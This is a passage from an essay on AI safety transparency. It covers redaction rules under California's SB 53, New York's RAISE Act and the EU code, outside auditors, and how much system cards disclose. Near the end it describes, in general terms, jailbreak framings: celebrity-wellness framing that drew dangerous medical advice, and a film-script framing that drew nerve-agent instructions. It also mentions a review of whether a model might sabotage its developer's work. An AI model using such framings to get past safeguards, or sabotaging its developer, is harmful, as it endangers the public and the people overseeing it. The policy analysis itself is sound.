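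| What they may remove | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Whatever would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Who has the full text | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The developer and the European Commission's AI Office |

A system card can serve as the report on a new model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so companies that already publish a good one may have little extra to write.

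Under both state laws, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why. This may be the most useful part of the rules, because readers can assess an explanation such as "We removed two paragraphs on prompts that defeated our biology filter, for public safety."

The weakness is that the developer decides what is "necessary", and nobody routinely compares the two versions. New York nearly had such a check, since the original bill would have let the state's attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and receives developers' reports. That office can make rules, so it may still ask to see more.

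Both states receive some information that the public doesn't. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists two such duties: to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and to report critical safety incidents. In New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The summaries cover models that a company has built but not released, about which outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing.

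According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027, the public is due to get an anonymized annual summary.

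Martinez, writing in a law review, points out that California's right to redact applies only to published documents. She sees this as a problem for developers, who may have promised business partners to keep some of the information confidential. But this limit helps oversight, because a regulator who receives the same redacted version as the public can't judge what was removed.

The European approach may give regulators far more information about a model than California's does, but it arguably gives the public less. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office their framework and model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions, and publish only summaries.

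### Auditors and outside reviewers

Somebody outside the company could check the redactions without the public seeing what is under them. Six companies will soon have auditors who might do this. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

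Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they publish a signed opinion on whether the accounts are fair, and investors can rely on it without reading the ledgers. An AI auditor who reports only to the company might improve the company's safety, but would give outsiders no new reason to believe the company's claims.

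METR's work for Anthropic is closer to a published opinion. Anthropic publishes risk reports, with some passages removed, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR read the full text of the first one, a 2025 pilot report on whether a model might sabotage the company's work, and published its own review. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in early 2026, it said that outside reviewers of later reports would get versions with few or no redactions.

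A reviewer who has both the full and redacted versions of a report can judge whether the missing text would change a reader's mind and whether publishing it would do harm. METR's assurance about the cuts to its Hugging Face report covered only the first question. It lets readers rely on the public version for most purposes, but it doesn't justify the cuts, since a passage can be unimportant to the conclusions and also harmless to publish.

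The second question is harder for a reviewer like METR. To judge whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon, the reviewer needs to know what weapon-makers lack, and to judge a trade secret, it needs to know what competitors have already worked out. The reviewer could at least publish how many redactions it disagreed with. If a company made 40 redactions and the reviewer disagreed with 15, readers would learn a good deal about the company without seeing the redacted passages.

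### Publishing the design and withholding the exploit

Reviewers and regulators still need a rule for which redactions are reasonable. Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers publish general information about a model's risks, especially risks already shown in other models, but disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, and first to those who can fix them. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cite their report.

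They also argue that companies can disclose much more before openness starts to reduce security, because the industry's practices are still immature. This seems right for information such as energy use, but less clearly so for the details of safeguards.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar rule, "open design and closed exploit details", from experience with open-source software. It proposes that public system cards cover a system's design, testing methods and oversight arrangements, and describe its hazards in general terms. Only trusted recipients would get the red-teaming prompts, filter thresholds and recipes for getting past the filters.

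The rule works well for clear cases. A list of the kinds of testing a company did counts as design, and a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent counts as an exploit. An entry from their own sample system card is harder to classify.

In the sample, users of an imaginary health chatbot discover that it gives dangerously wrong medical advice if they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer makes a filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and tells the chatbot to refer such questions to a doctor. The developer then publishes an entry with a reference number, the name "Model bypass via social/pop-culture framing", and a summary of the fix.

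Anyone who reads the entry's name could write a working prompt in a minute, at least for a chatbot that still has the flaw, even though the entry contains no prompt and so seems to describe the hazard only in general terms. The entry also reveals roughly what the filter now looks for, so an attacker knows to leave out the celebrities and try something else.

Publishing the flaw still seems right. The developer has already fixed it, and the people most likely to be hurt are the chatbot's own users, some of whom may be following its earlier advice. They can protect themselves only if someone tells them. Other companies with health chatbots can test for the same problem, and few attackers have much use for bad medical advice.

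Now suppose that an equally detailed entry describes how a general chatbot gave instructions for making a nerve agent when users asked for them as part of a film script, a problem the developer has fixed. The potential victims are now strangers who can't protect themselves by reading a system card, and several other companies' models may have the same weakness. It would be better to tell those companies privately, wait a few weeks for their fixes, and then publish an entry that says a framing technique got past the chemistry safeguards but doesn't name the technique.

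The rule as written treats the two entries alike because it depends only on how specific they are. To distinguish them, a developer also has to ask who can repair the flaw, whether they have done so, and whether the likely victims could use a warning. In the medical case, the developer could also leave out the description of the filter, because patients need to know that the advice was wrong but gain nothing from learning which words the filter now detects.
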